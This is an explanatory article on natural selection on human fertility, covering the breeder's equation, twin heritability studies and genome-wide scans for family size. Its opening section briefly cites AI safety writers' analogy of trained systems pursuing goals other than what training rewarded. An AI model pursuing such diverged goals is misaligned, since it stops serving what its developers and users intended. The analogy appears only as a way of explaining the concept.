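# Natural selection on human fertility today, and whether populations are re-adapting to low birth rates

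## How selection on fertility works and how its speed is calculated

Natural selection on human fertility makes inherited characteristics that lead to larger families more common over the generations, because people who have more children pass on more copies of their genes. It operates wherever family sizes differ and genes account for some of the difference. When many children died young, natural selection worked largely through survival. It continues despite modern medicine, but now that nearly every child in a rich country reaches adulthood, it works mainly through who has children and how many.

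Birth rates in those same countries have fallen a long way. Demographers call the shift from high death and birth rates to low ones the demographic transition. They track the fall in births with the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have if she experienced today's birth rates at every age. A generation replaces itself at about 2.1 children per woman where child mortality is low, and more than half of the world's countries are now below that level (Henneberg and Rühli, 2026, *Biological Consequences of Declining Human Fertility*). This is odd from an evolutionary point of view, because a couple in a rich country could feed and raise six children, yet most stop at one or two. Selection favours inherited traits that leave more descendants, so an inherited tendency to stop early should become rarer. Researchers can calculate whether this is happening and how fast.

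Humans evolved sexual desire, attachment to infants and a concern for status, rather than a general wish to leave as many gene copies as possible. For most of human history these drives produced children fairly reliably, because sex led to pregnancy. Contraception now lets people have sex without pregnancy, and schooling and paid careers offer routes to status that compete with child-rearing. Proxy divergence is when drives that once led to offspring no longer do so reliably because the environment has changed. Writers on AI safety use it as an analogy for trained systems that pursue something other than what their training rewarded. Re-adaptation would be genetic change that brings behaviour back toward high reproductive success in the new environment.

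### What counts as fitness

A person's inclusive genetic fitness is their contribution of gene copies to later generations, through their own offspring and their effects on relatives. Nobody can measure that for a whole population, so researchers count children. Completed fertility is the number of children a person has had by the end of their reproductive years. Dividing it by the average for people born in the same year gives relative lifetime reproductive success, the usual measure of fitness in human studies. The division removes the general trend in fertility, so a woman with three children scores 0.5 if the average for her birth year was six, and 2 if it was 1.5.

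Mills and Tropf (2024), in *Genetics and Reproductive Behaviour*, call the number of children a person has a largely imperfect proxy for fitness. One reason is that it ignores when the children are born. Suppose two lineages each start with one newborn girl, and every woman has two surviving daughters, at age 20 in the first lineage and at age 30 in the second. After sixty years, the first lineage has produced a generation of eight women and the second a generation of four, although completed fertility is the same in both. The choice of measure can also greatly change estimates of the genetic variance in fitness. *Estimating the additive genetic variance for relative fitness* (Arun, Angus-Henry and colleagues, 2025) compares two studies of largely the same red deer. The estimate was 0.1 when fitness meant lifetime offspring and 0.64 when it meant contribution to population growth.

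### Ten women

Suppose ten women born in the same year, all now past childbearing, had 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3 and 4 children. That makes 16 children, or a mean of 1.6 per woman, which is plausible for a rich country.

If the 16 children are asked how many children their mother had, three answer "one", six answer "two", three answer "three" and four answer "four". Their answers add up to 40, an average of 2.5. This is higher than the average for the women themselves because the two childless women are not counted, while the mother of four is counted four times.

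The difference between the two means, 2.5 − 1.6 = 0.9 children, is the selection differential. In general, this is the mean of a trait among parents, weighted by their number of children, minus its mean among all adults. For family size, it always equals the variance divided by the mean (here 1.44 / 1.6). A population with small families can therefore be under strong selection, provided that some people have no children and others have several.

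The next generation will not have 0.9 more children each, because children inherit genes and not family sizes. The mother of four may have had a strong wish for children, or she may have had twins, a devout husband or a cheap house. Heritability, written h², is the share of the variation in a trait, in one population at one time, that genetic differences account for. It sets how much of the differential carries over, and the rule that says so is the breeder's equation:

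change per generation = h² × selection differential

The ten women's differential produces a change of 0.09 children per generation if heritability is 0.1, and 0.27 if it is 0.3. Both heritabilities are realistic. Mills and Tropf (2015) report in *The Biodemography of Fertility* that twin studies have put the heritability of women's family size at between 24 and 43 percent, while an analysis of measured DNA differences between unrelated people attributed about 10 percent of the variation to those differences.

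The choice between them greatly changes how long a return to replacement fertility would take. The ten women average 0.5 children below replacement. If only genes changed and the pace held steady, a gain of 0.27 per generation would close the gap in just under two generations, or about 55 years if a generation lasts 30 years. A gain of 0.09 would take more than five and a half generations, or about 165 years. The calculation also assumes that selection acts as strongly on fathers as on mothers, which is true if each couple has all its children together. If fathers' dispositions had no effect on the number of children, the response would be half as large, because half of every child's genes come from the father.

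Researchers who study other traits, such as height or the age at which women have their first child, usually report a selection gradient instead. This is the slope of relative reproductive success on the trait, usually per standard deviation, a measure of how widely people spread around the average. Among the ten women, one standard deviation of family size is 1.2 children, and the gradient is 0.75. Using standard deviations lets researchers compare traits measured in different units, and multiplying the gradient by the heritability gives the predicted change in standard deviations. A trait with a gradient of −0.1 and a heritability of 0.4 should fall by 0.04 standard deviations per generation, which is too little to detect without a very large sample.

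### When the breeder's equation misleads

The breeder's equation comes from animal breeding, where it works well because breeders know why some animals leave offspring. A farmer who keeps only the heaviest rams knows that they left lambs because of their weight. In a natural population, nobody chooses which individuals reproduce, and a trait can be associated with reproductive success without causing it. Suppose that well-fed children grow taller and are also more likely to marry and have families. Tall adults will then have more children, and because height is heritable, the equation predicts taller descendants. The descendants will not be taller, because the association came from good food, which genes do not transmit. A correlation with another trait that affects fitness can mislead in the same way. Morrissey, Kruuk and Wilson, in *The danger of applying the breeder's equation in observational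 studies*, warn that the simple form of the equation assumes there is no such correlation.

The Robertson–Price identity, which the geneticists Alan Robertson and George Price reached separately around 1970, avoids the assumption. A person's genetic value for a trait is the summed average effect of their genes on it. The identity states that

change in the mean genetic value = covariance of genetic value with relative fitness

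Covariance measures how much two quantities vary together. If people with genes for tallness have more children than average, the mean genetic value for height rises by the covariance between that genetic value and the number of children relative to the average, whatever the reason for the extra children. But if tall people have more children only because eating well in childhood made them both taller and more fertile, that covariance is zero and the mean genetic value doesn't change.

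Hajduk, Walling and colleagues (2020), in *The 'algebra of evolution'*, show how one formula turns into the other. If the trait alone causes the differences in fitness, then a centimetre of height that comes from genes must affect fitness exactly as much as a centimetre from any other source:

genetic covariance / genetic variance = total covariance / total variance

Multiplying both sides by the genetic variance turns the left side into the Robertson–Price identity and the right side into the breeder's equation. On the right, genetic variance divided by total variance is the heritability, and the total covariance between the trait and relative fitness is the selection differential. If the two sides differ, something other than the trait itself is contributing to the covariance between the trait and fitness.

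The breeder's equation and the Robertson–Price identity do give different results in wild populations. On the Scottish island of Hirta, large Soay sheep survive better and leave more lambs than small ones, and size is heritable, yet the sheep have not grown larger. Morrissey, Parker and colleagues (2012), in *The Prediction of Adaptive Evolution*, applied both formulas to the flock, and only the breeder's equation predicted an increase in size. Hajduk and colleagues found a similar discrepancy in superb fairy-wrens, small Australian birds of which 40 percent die in the four weeks after leaving the nest. Heavier nestlings were more likely to survive, with a gradient of 0.108, but the genetic gradient was −0.025. Good conditions in some weeks and years seem to make chicks both heavier and more likely to survive. The interval around the genetic estimate is wide, from −0.19 to 0.107, so this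 result is suggestive at best, even with 3,808 nestlings.

This problem largely disappears for family size itself, because fitness is then the same count on a different scale, and both formulas reduce to the genetic variance in family size divided by its mean. The ten-woman calculation is therefore only as accurate as the heritability estimate used in it. That estimate may be too high, since daughters may resemble their mothers through religion, schooling or income as well as through genes. The problem seen in the sheep could still affect predictions for every other trait that researchers have linked to family size.

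As Morrissey and colleagues note, the identity does not show what form selection takes, and a covariance can arise by chance, without selection. The identity is also only the first half of a longer equation by Price. The second half covers changes between parents and offspring in how a trait is expressed, for example because the environment has changed, and these changes account for most of the historical fall in birth rates.

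### Why fertility should not be heritable, and why it is

For decades geneticists neglected fertility as an unpromising subject, partly, according to Mills and Tropf, because of an argument that the geneticist Ronald Fisher published in 1930. According to Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, selection raises mean fitness at a rate equal to the additive genetic variance in fitness, the part of the genetic variance that parents transmit dependably to their offspring. In the example of the ten women, the variance of relative fitness is 0.56. At a heritability of 0.3, the genetic part is 0.17, so selection should raise the mean of 1.6 by 17 percent, or 0.27, the same result as before.

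A gene variant that increases the number of surviving offspring spreads, but it contributes to heritable differences in fitness only until everyone has it. After thousands of generations in a steady environment, selection should have fixed or eliminated every variant with a consistent effect on fitness, apart from a few new mutations. At equilibrium, fitness and the traits most closely tied to it should therefore show almost no heritable variation.

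Some of the evidence fits. *The Origin of Additive Genetic Variance Driven by Positive Selection* (2020) brings together studies which found that, among wild female red deer, the heritability of lifetime offspring number is zero, while leg and jaw length are much more heritable. In humans, the heritability of height is about 0.8, far above any estimate for family size.

But a low heritability can mean either little genetic variation or a great deal of luck. Bonnet, Morrissey and colleagues (2022), in *Genetic variance in fitness indicates rapid contemporary adaptive evolution in wild animals*, separated the two in 19 populations of wild birds and mammals, using lifetime records for nearly 250,000 individuals. The heritability of fitness averaged only 3 percent, because chance deaths added so much non-genetic variation. The genetic variance in relative fitness, which sets the speed of adaptation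 in Fisher's theorem, averaged 0.185, about double earlier estimates. Some of the individual results look high. Arun and colleagues observe that the values above 0.4, for spotted hyenas and two blue tit populations, imply growth of nearly 50 percent every generation in a constant environment. Even so, the equilibrium argument is clearly too strong. The review *Understanding and using quantitative genetic variation* (2010) acknowledges that biologists still cannot adequately explain why so much variation survives in traits closely tied to fitness.

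Humans have a more specific reason to depart from Fisher's equilibrium: their reproductive environment has changed abruptly. In 1750, a woman who longed for babies and a woman who was indifferent to them might both have married at 24, without reliable contraception, and had seven children each. Their difference in temperament would not have affected family size, so selection could not have removed it. In 1990, the same two women might have had three children and none, respectively. Their genes would be the same, but the new environment makes a heritable difference between them affect fitness, so selection can now act on it.

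The demographer J. Richard Udry proposed a general version of this in 1996, as Mills and Tropf recount. He suggested that the freer people are to choose when and whether to have children, the more their inherited dispositions should show. A study of 100,000 sibling pairs born between 1810 and 1870 in the Dutch province of Zeeland found that the heritability of family size rose as birth rates began to fall, especially for women in towns and in religiously liberal areas. Danish twins show a related pattern.

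Henneberg and Rühli argue instead that effective birth control has pushed the heritability of fertility close to zero, because most women now have one or two children whatever their biological capacity. In support they cite the opportunity for selection, which is the variance in family size divided by the square of its mean. It was 0.26 in a nineteenth-century Polish village and 0.10 among schoolteachers in a small Polish town in 1978. There were only 31 teachers, however. A group with more childless women and a few larger families scores much higher, and the ten women above score 0.56. The disagreement is also about which trait is under selection. Henneberg and Rühli's argument concerns fecundity, the bodily capacity to have children. Birth control may well weaken selection on fecundity while strengthening selection on the wish to have children.

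Populations of other species have adapted to harsh new conditions, such as metal-laden soils, herbicides and severe drought, within 5 to 20 generations, according to *Realization of ongoing evolutionary adaptation in the field* (2026). At 30 years per human generation, that is 150 to 600 years. Humans would probably adapt to low birth rates more slowly, because a preference for small families only reduces the number of children people have, whereas herbicides kill plants.

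### Reading selection in DNA

Twin and family studies can estimate heritability without identifying any genes. To find the variants involved, researchers run a genome-wide association study. People differ at millions of single positions in their DNA, and laboratory chips can read many of these from blood or saliva. For each position, the researchers test whether people who carry more copies of one version tend to have more of the trait, for example more children. Because they run about a million tests, they accept a result only if chance alone would produce it less than five times in a hundred million. A variant that passes marks a region of the genome, but the variant that affects the trait may be another one nearby. Researchers must also correct for population stratification, differences in ancestry that coincide with differences in environment and so create false genetic associations.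 The variants that pass usually explain only a small part of the heritability that twin studies report.

A polygenic score is a sum over many variants, each weighted by its estimated effect. If one variant goes with 0.02 extra children per copy and another with 0.01 fewer, a person with two copies of the first and one of the second scores 0.03. Real scores may add up thousands of such terms. The score predicts only part of a trait and is a poor guide to any one person, but averages over large groups can be informative. Researchers can compare the mean score of people born in 1920 with that of people born in 1970. They can also apply the Robertson–Price identity to the score, using its covariance with relative lifetime reproductive success in one generation to predict how far selection will move its mean in the next. The weights carry over any bias in the study that estimated them, and they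 describe effects in the environment where that study took place.

### Selection, genetic change and birth rates

The claims that selection is happening, that genes are changing, and that birth rates will rise are easy to confuse. Each needs different evidence, because selection does not guarantee genetic change, nor genetic change a rise in birth rates.

Selection is happening if people with some heritable characteristic have more children than others, and one generation of data is enough to show this. Mills and Tropf treat any non-zero heritability of fertility as a sign of ongoing selection. By that standard, it is close to settled that selection is happening today.

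To show that genes are changing, researchers have to find that variants differ in frequency between generations and rule out migration and chance as the cause. A single generation of selection may barely change these frequencies. Mills and Tropf point out that cultural forces drive much of the selection on people today, and that these forces change quickly. They add that only selection sustained in one direction over many generations produces significant genetic change. If educated women have fewer children in one generation and more in the next, the two effects largely cancel.

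Whether birth rates will rise depends on both genes and environment. Relative fitness doesn't show how many births there will be in total, because it measures only each person's share of the next generation. If every family in a population were half as large, each person's relative fitness would stay the same, but the population would shrink far faster. Smith, Doulcier and colleagues, in *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models*, describe this as a key limitation of models that assign only relative fitness, because the population's size has to come from outside the model. Fisher's theorem is limited in a similar way. It covers only the part of the change in mean fitness that selection causes, and Fisher added separate terms for a deteriorating environment and for crowding, as Grafen (2020) explains in *A simple completion of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection*.

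The other terms can offset large gains from selection. Bonnet and colleagues studied 19 wild populations, and in half of them selection was tending to raise mean fitness by at least 10 percent per generation. That is enough for exponential growth, but none of the populations grew exponentially. Similarly, several studies predicted that selection in humans would lead to earlier first births, but European women postponed them on a massive scale over the second half of the twentieth century. Mills and Tropf call this mismatch a population paradox.

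The birth rate can fall while selection favors genes for larger families. In the example of the ten women, if selection adds 0.27 children in a generation, the higher of the two estimates, while costly housing and later marriage take away 0.3, mean family size falls from 1.6 to 1.57 even though the genes have changed. Likewise, a baby boom is not evidence of genetic change, and a projection in which inherited fertility reverses the decline needs an assumption about the future environment as well as a heritability estimate.

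## Danish twins before, during and after the fall in birth rates

Most estimates of the heritability of family size come from studies of twins. Denmark has records of nearly every twin pair born there since 1870, so researchers can compare women who had children at different stages of the fall in birth rates.

### How the twin method works

Identical twins develop from a single fertilised egg and have the same DNA. Fraternal twins develop from two eggs and, like other siblings, share on average half of the genetic variants that differ between people. Both kinds usually grow up in the same home at the same time. So if identical twins are more alike in family size than fraternal twins, and the two kinds differ only in how much DNA they share, genes must account for the extra resemblance.

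To put a number on this, geneticists divide the variation in family size into shares. The share due to genes whose effects simply add up is the heritability, h². They write c² for the share due to whatever twins have in common from growing up together, such as their parents' income or religion. Everything else, including partners, luck and errors in the data, makes twins differ. The two correlations are then

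identical-twin correlation = h² + c²

fraternal-twin correlation = ½h² + c²

Subtracting one from the other removes c² and leaves half of h², so doubling the difference gives the heritability:

h² = 2 × (identical-twin correlation − fraternal-twin correlation)

*Education, Fertility, and Heritability* (Kohler and Rodgers 2003) covers Danish twins born from 1953 to 1962. Among the men, the correlation in number of children was 0.30 for the 524 identical pairs and 0.17 for the 822 fraternal pairs. Doubling the difference gives a heritability of 0.26, which leaves 0.04 of the variation for shared upbringing and 0.70 for everything else. The full statistical model gave a heritability of 0.25, though with a 95 percent interval from 0.04 to 0.36.

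For women the correlations were 0.38 for identical twins and 0.16 for fraternal twins, so the formula gives a heritability of 0.44. That is more than the identical twins' whole correlation, which leaves an impossible share of −0.06 for upbringing. The fitted model, which does not allow negative shares, gave 0.35 for genes and 0.02 for upbringing. Kohler and Rodgers suggest that some variants may have effects only in combination. Identical twins share every combination but fraternal twins share few, which would pull the fraternal correlation below half of the identical one.

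If that is right, selection can change fertility less than 0.35 implies, because a parent passes on a random half of their genes, which breaks up most combinations. If the combinations are all between a person's two copies of the same gene, which geneticists call dominance, fraternal twins share a quarter of them. The additive share is then four times the fraternal correlation minus the identical one, which for these women is 0.64 − 0.38, or 0.26.

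### A heritability that rose, fell and rose again

Kohler, Rodgers and Christensen (1999), in *Is Fertility Behavior in Our Genes?*, studied Danish twins born from 1870 to 1910 and from 1953 to 1964. Genes accounted for about 30 to 50 percent of the variation in family size among women born between 1880 and 1890, and again among women born after 1955. The share was substantially smaller for women born before 1880 or between these two periods. In a later chapter, Kohler and Rodgers describe heritability as going from essentially 0 to 0.40 and back within very short periods. Among men, genes generally had a smaller influence on family size and upbringing a larger one, without the same swings.

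The genes of Danish women cannot have changed much in a decade or two, but their circumstances did. The women of the first peak had their children while Danish couples were beginning to limit births within marriage, and those of the second had the pill, more schooling and better access to paid work. Kohler and colleagues note that genetic effects are strongest where people control their fertility deliberately and opportunities are fairly equal. They conclude that the genes act mainly on behaviour and on the motivation to have children, as Udry's hypothesis suggests. The low values between the peaks fit the other half of that hypothesis, that inherited dispositions have little effect on fertility during war, economic crisis or when norms about family size are strong.

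Such an unstable heritability makes predictions difficult. In the earlier example of ten women, the selection differential was 0.9 children, so a heritability of 0.4 predicts a gain of 0.36 children per generation, or 1.08 over three generations. If the heritability fell to zero in the middle generation, the total would be 0.72. Even this lower figure assumes that the same genetic variants matter at both peaks in heritability. The women with large families may have been those least inclined to plan ahead in 1905, and those who most enjoyed babies in 1985. If different genes influenced these traits, selection in the first period would not have raised birth rates in the second.

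Kohler and Rodgers examined schooling as a possible, more specific cause, using 2,395 pairs of female twins born from 1953 to 1970. Each additional year of primary and secondary school was associated with a rise of about 0.05 in the identical-twin correlation and almost no change in the fraternal one. The identical-twin correlation also rose with year of birth, from below 0.4 for women born in the mid-1950s to above 0.55 for those born in the late 1960s, and longer schooling accounted for part of this rise. These results also fit Udry's hypothesis.

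Two problems weaken this evidence. The birth records ended in 1998, when the youngest women were still under 30, so the figures for later cohorts partly reflect when women had children rather than how many they would eventually have. And if additive genes explained the effect of schooling, the correlation between fraternal twins should have risen by about 0.025 per year of school, roughly half the rise for identical twins. The estimate was −0.007 with a standard error of 0.022, which is too imprecise to show whether additive genes were responsible.

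The genes involved seem to have little to do with staying in education. Only about 0.3 percent of the genetic variance in Danish women's family size also affected their years of higher education. However, a Finnish twin study that Mills and Tropf review found that educated women's lower chance of having any children was largely genetic in origin.

### Sweden and Finland

Other countries may not have gone through the same swings. Mills and Tropf list a heritability of 0.24 for both men and women among Swedish twins born from 1915 to 1929, between the two Danish groups. Heritability was therefore not close to zero everywhere between the peaks.

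Finnish church records show no rise in the heritability of number of children. Bolund and Lummaa (2017), in *The effects of resource availability and the demographic transition*, used family trees instead of twins, so they could compare many kinds of relatives across up to six generations. They estimated the heritability at 0.16 for people born before 1880 and 0.09 for people born later, when Finnish birth and death rates were falling. The intervals overlap (0.11 to 0.21, and 0.04 to 0.17), so the decline may not be real. The later group also combines everyone born after 1880 and has only 1,005 members, so a brief peak could have been averaged out. An earlier and larger analysis of the same population, which Bolund and Lummaa cite, found that the genetic variance in the timing of births increased during the transition, while the genetic variance in number of children did not change.

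One part of the Finnish data does fit Udry's hypothesis. Among people born before 1880, landowners had about three times as much genetic variance in number of children as the landless, who suffered more from famine and epidemics. Hardship may have kept inherited differences among the landless from affecting how many children they had. But total variance was also much larger among landowners, so heritability was only slightly higher for them (0.19 against 0.14).

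Selection on number of children would achieve little if people from large families had few children themselves. This did not happen in the Swedish twins, where the genetic influences on number of children and number of grandchildren overlapped completely. Bolund and Lummaa found a slightly weaker link in Finland, with a genetic correlation of 0.92 before 1880 and 0.88 afterwards, where 1 means complete overlap. Number of children is therefore a reasonable guide to longer-term reproductive success in both countries. The correlation was lowest among landless Finns before 1880, at 0.79, with an interval reaching down to 0.36.

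### Timing and the wish for children

Several other twin estimates often cited with these are for the age at which women have their first child. Mills and Tropf report a heritability of 0.26 for Finnish women and similar results from Britain and Australia, but no significant genetic effect in an American sample. Behrman, Petersen and colleagues found none among Danish women either, with age at first birth varying between families but not between sisters. The British estimate was low for women who began having children at the end of the Second World War or in the economic crises of the 1970s and 1980s, and about 0.40 for those who began in the 1950s and 1960s. Some of the disagreement may come from how studies treat childless women, who have no age at first birth. Most studies leave them out, and including them changed the British results strongly but in no consistent direction.

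If genes influence family size through what people want, wishes should be heritable too. Rodgers, Kohler and colleagues (2001), in *Behavior genetic modeling of human fertility*, studied the age at which Danish twins born from 1953 to 1959 had first tried to have a child. An attempt reflects people's wishes more closely than a birth does, because a birth also depends on being able to conceive. The heritability of age at first attempt was 0.52 for women and 0.35 for men, compared with about 0.30 for number of children in both sexes. However, only around 10 percent of the genetic variance in number of children was linked to the timing of the first attempt, so wanting a child early is evidently different from wanting many children. The data also depend on the twins' memory of when they had started trying.

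Mills and Tropf describe an American study that is more relevant to re-adaptation because it covered how many children people wanted. Genetic differences in desired family size affected both when people had their next child and how many children they ended up with. Re-adaptation would need this kind of heritable desire for children, one that leads people to have them. The study found no genetic variance in people's intentions about when to have children.

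The number of children people have is, on its own, a poor guide to this desire. *Sexual dimorphism in the genetic influence on human childlessness*, a Swedish twin study, does not distinguish people who did not want children from people who could not have them. The desire for children can also run in families for reasons other than genes. In *The mediating role of trust in government in intergenerational transmission*, a 2024 survey study of ideal family size in China, each additional sibling was associated with about 0.14 more children in the respondent's ideal family. Someone from a large family may have inherited a fondness for children or may simply regard a large family as normal.

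### Could the twin estimates be too high?

The doubling formula is correct only if identical twins do not have more similar environments than fraternal twins in ways that affect family size. There are reasons to doubt this equal-environments assumption. Identical twins look alike, which may give them similar prospects of marriage, and they may stay in closer contact as adults. If one sister's baby prompts the other to have one, and this happens more often among identical twins, their correlation in family size rises. Doubling would turn an extra 0.05 in that correlation into 0.10 of spurious heritability.

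In defence of the assumption, Kohler and Rodgers cite studies of twins whose families were wrong about whether they were identical or fraternal. How closely these twins resembled each other usually matched their true type rather than the type their families believed. This is good evidence that parents do not create the resemblance by treating identical twins alike, but it is less helpful on whether adult twins influence each other's decisions about children. Kohler and Rodgers add that studies of cousins, half-siblings and full siblings have reached similar conclusions about fertility. The estimate could also be too low, rather than too high, if people choose partners who share their inclinations, because fraternal twins would then inherit more in common than the formula allows.

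Twins may also be unusual in their fertility. No twin is an only child, so twin studies miss people whose parents stopped at one. The tendency to have fraternal twins is inherited, and may go with other genes for high fertility. These concerns seem minor in practice. Kohler, Knudsen and colleagues compared 14,600 Danish twins with the general population in *The Fertility Pattern of Twins and the General Population Compared*, and found that the two groups had very similar numbers of children, although female twins started having them slightly later.

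Comparing unrelated people provides a more independent check. Any two strangers share slightly more or slightly fewer DNA variants than average. If those who share more also tend to have more similar family sizes, genes are the likely reason, because strangers did not grow up together. Tropf, Stulp and colleagues (2015), in *Human Fertility, Molecular Genetics, and Natural Selection in Modern Societies*, made this comparison for 4,865 British and Dutch women aged 45 or over, using about a million positions in the genome. They estimated that common variants explain 10 percent of the variation in number of children, the figure used earlier for the ten women. The standard error is 5 points, so the true figure could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 20 percent. For age at first birth, the estimate was 15 percent. Variants associated with a later first birth also tended to be associated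 with fewer children, with a genetic correlation of −0.62.

The 10 percent figure is well below the 20 to 30 percent that Tropf and colleagues take as typical of family studies. They give two possible reasons: shared environments may inflate the family estimates, and comparing strangers misses variants, especially rare ones, that the measured positions do not track. Gene combinations could also explain some of the gap, since they raise the identical-twin correlation but contribute little to the resemblance between strangers.

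Pooling different populations can lower the estimate further. Suppose the heritability of family size is 0.2 in both Britain and the Netherlands, but entirely different variants affect family size in each. With equal samples, about half of all possible pairs consist of one British and one Dutch woman, and sharing variants does not make these pairs more alike in family size. The pooled estimate would be about 0.1, half the true value. Combining women born decades apart has the same effect if which genes influence family size changes over time, as the Danish results suggest it might. Tropf and colleagues allow for this possibility, and their sample combines women from both countries, born from 1919 onwards.

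The lower pooled figure may still be more useful for forecasting over several generations. A variant that raises family size only among Dutch women born in the 1950s adds to the heritability in that group, but selection cannot keep favouring it once conditions change. Pooling averages out such effects and leaves mainly those that persist across countries and generations.

### What parents and children should have in common

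Twin estimates also predict how similar parents and children should be in family size. A parent passes half of their genes to each child, so if only additive genes make them alike, the correlation between them is half the heritability. A heritability of 0.3 therefore predicts a parent–child correlation of 0.15. Among the ten women, the mother of four had 2.4 children more than the average. If family sizes are equally spread in the next generation, her daughters should have only 0.36 more than their own generation's average, a difference that can be hard to notice even though the tendency is quite heritable.

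The prediction also assumes that heritability is the same in both generations. If it differs, the expected correlation is half the square root of the product of the two heritabilities, even when the same genes matter throughout. A heritability of 0.05 among mothers and 0.4 among daughters gives a correlation of only 0.07. Mothers and daughters can therefore resemble each other weakly across a period of rapid change even if genetic influence is strong by the end of it.

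Lynch (2016), in *Parents face quantity–quality trade-offs between reproduction and investment in offspring in Iceland*, used Iceland's national genealogy for people born from 1700 to 1919 and found a parent–child correlation of 0.00 in number of children. Full siblings had a correlation of 0.19, although they share no more of their genes on average than a parent and child do. Lynch concludes that upbringing made the siblings alike. Additive genetic effects can hardly have mattered much in this population, unless something offset them. Competition within families may have done so, since each additional sibling was associated with 0.07 fewer children of one's own. A child who inherited a tendency to have many children would often also have grown up with many siblings and fewer resources.

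Lynch also tested the siblings' DNA. Full siblings share half of their variants on average, but some pairs share slightly more or less. Among 8,456 pairs, those who shared more were no more alike in family size, so the estimated genetic effect was 0.00. The estimated family effect was 0.13. The reported standard error of the genetic effect, 0.05, would exclude most twin estimates, but it looks far too small. The amount that siblings share varies by only about four percentage points, so a sample of this size should give a standard error closer to 0.3. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether the heritability is 0, 0.1 or 0.3.

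One pattern in Lynch's older records resembles the Danish findings. Parent–child and sibling correlations were higher in decades when Icelanders had fewer children. Mills and Tropf likewise cite evidence that family resemblance in number of children increased during the twentieth century. Neither result shows whether genes or upbringing became more important.

The oldest estimate has the same weakness. Fisher found a parent–child correlation of 0.20 among about 2,000 British aristocrats born in the late nineteenth century, and doubled it to get a heritability of 0.40. Doubling is only right if genes were the only relevant thing parents passed on, but these parents also passed on wealth, religion and ideas about family size. Genes would account for 0.15 of the correlation if the heritability was 0.3, but only 0.05 if it was 0.1, as in the comparison of unrelated people, which would leave three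 quarters of the resemblance to other causes.

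## A genome scan of 785,604 people for number of children

In *Genome-wide analysis identifies genetic effects on reproductive success and ongoing natural selection*, Mathieson, Day and colleagues (2023) searched the genomes of 785,604 people of European ancestry for genes that affect family size. Twin studies and comparisons of unrelated people don't show which genes these are. The search also tests for natural selection, because variants that lead to larger families should become more common.

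The researchers scanned for two outcomes, the number of children a person had and whether the person was childless. These can have different causes. Shyness might keep someone from ever finding a partner but have little effect on whether a couple has a third child. The data on number of children came from 45 studies, according to *The impact of reproductive factors on the metabolic profile of females*, a paper that reuses the results. The analysis counted childless people as having zero children and adjusted for ancestry and year of birth. Without the adjustment for year of birth, any variant more common among older participants would seem to increase family size, because older generations had more children.

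The scan found 43 regions of the genome. Mikhailova (2023) reports in *Problems with studying directional natural selection in humans* that 28 are associated with number of children in both sexes, six with number of children in one sex only, and nine with childlessness. Mikhailova also reports that the results for 35 regions held up among 34,367 Finnish women. That sample is too small to confirm such weak effects individually, so the results probably agree in the general direction of the effects.

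### A fiftieth of a child

Seven years earlier, Barban, Jansen and colleagues had found only 12 regions in *Genome-wide analysis identifies 12 loci influencing human reproductive behavior* (2016). They scanned 343,072 people for number of children and 251,151 for age at first birth. Ten regions were associated with age at first birth and three with number of children, including one associated with both.

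The effects were tiny. In two of the three regions linked to number of children, each copy of the variant added or subtracted about 0.02 children, compared with an average of 2.3 children per person in the sample. In the third, the effect was 0.04 children per copy, in men only. At 0.02 per copy, carrying two copies would mean one child more or fewer for every 25 people.

A variant of this size accounts for about 0.01 percent of the variation in family size, so scans need several hundred thousand people to detect it. Mathieson and colleagues found 34 variants for number of children. If each had an effect this large, together they would account for about a third of one percent of the variation. The true figure is probably lower, because a larger sample mostly adds variants with weaker effects.

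Selection changes the frequency of such a variant very slowly. Suppose a gene has two equally common versions, and one adds 0.02 children per copy. By the Robertson–Price identity, that version should rise from 50 to 50.2 percent in one generation. It would reach about 52 percent after ten generations, or 300 years.

Number of children is, as Mikhailova notes, among the most polygenic traits known, so the variants that pass the threshold are a small part of the total. In *No genome-wide correlations and little shared genetic architecture between reproductive life-history traits*, Young, Erten and colleagues (2026) used the results for all 785,604 people to estimate that common variants together account for 2.2 percent of the variation in number of children, with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points.

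A family-based analysis gave an estimate of 2.7 percent, with a standard error of 0.8. Siblings inherit their genes at random from the same two parents, so differences in ancestry between families cannot create a false association among them. Confounding by ancestry has misled researchers about other traits, but it doesn't seem to have inflated the 2.2 percent estimate much.

At a heritability of 0.022, the average number of children in the earlier example of ten women would rise by only 0.02 per generation. Closing the gap to replacement would take 25 generations, or about 750 years, instead of the 55 or 165 years calculated from the higher heritabilities.

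That may be too slow, because the scan pools many countries and generations. Mills and Tropf describe an analysis of 35,062 people from six countries, in which pooling hid up to 75 percent of the genetic effects on number of children and 40 percent of those on the timing of births, but none of those on height. If the larger scan also misses three quarters of the effects, the heritability within one country and generation would be about 9 percent, close to the 10 percent that Tropf and colleagues found in British and Dutch women.

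Young and colleagues prefer another explanation for the low pooled figures. For age at first birth, they estimated a heritability of 24 percent among 6,260 Dutch women but only 4 percent from the largest pooled scan. They attribute the difference mainly to better removal of environmental influences that are correlated with genes. Both explanations could be partly right. Their Dutch estimate for number of children, 12.8 percent with a standard error of 9.8, is too imprecise to settle the question.

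### What the variants do

Many of the 43 regions have a known role in reproduction. Mathieson and colleagues link them to the timing of puberty, age at first birth, the regulation of sex hormones, age at menopause and endometriosis, a disease in which tissue like the lining of the womb grows outside the womb and can cause infertility. According to Mikhailova, most belong to the chain of hormonal signals that runs from the brain to the ovaries and testes. None of the regions reached significance in genome-wide scans for educational attainment, church attendance or social deprivation.

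This is hard to reconcile with Henneberg and Rühli's view that birth control has practically ended selection on fecundity, except for removing mutations that cause complete sterility. If they were right, variants that affect hormones or endometriosis should no longer affect how many children people have. Mills and Tropf suggest that late parenthood may have made some of these variants matter more. A woman whose fertility fell sharply at 36 could have had several children by then in 1850, but she may have none today if she first tries at 37.

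One variant, in the gene ARHGAP27, changes one amino acid in the protein the gene encodes. Carriers have more children but a shorter reproductive lifespan, which Mathieson and colleagues interpret as a trade-off between how intensively people reproduce and how quickly their reproductive system ages. Such trade-offs could help explain why selection has not eliminated all heritable variation in fertility. The balance may also have shifted, because losing a fertile year or two has little effect on family size if a couple stops at two children, but could mean one fewer birth if they never deliberately stop.

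Young and colleagues looked for a broader trade-off of this kind, between reproduction and the most common form of breast cancer. In theory, variants that raise the risk of cancer late in life could persist because they lead carriers to reproduce earlier or more. The genetic correlations of cancer risk with age at first menstruation, age at first birth and number of children were all low and not significant.

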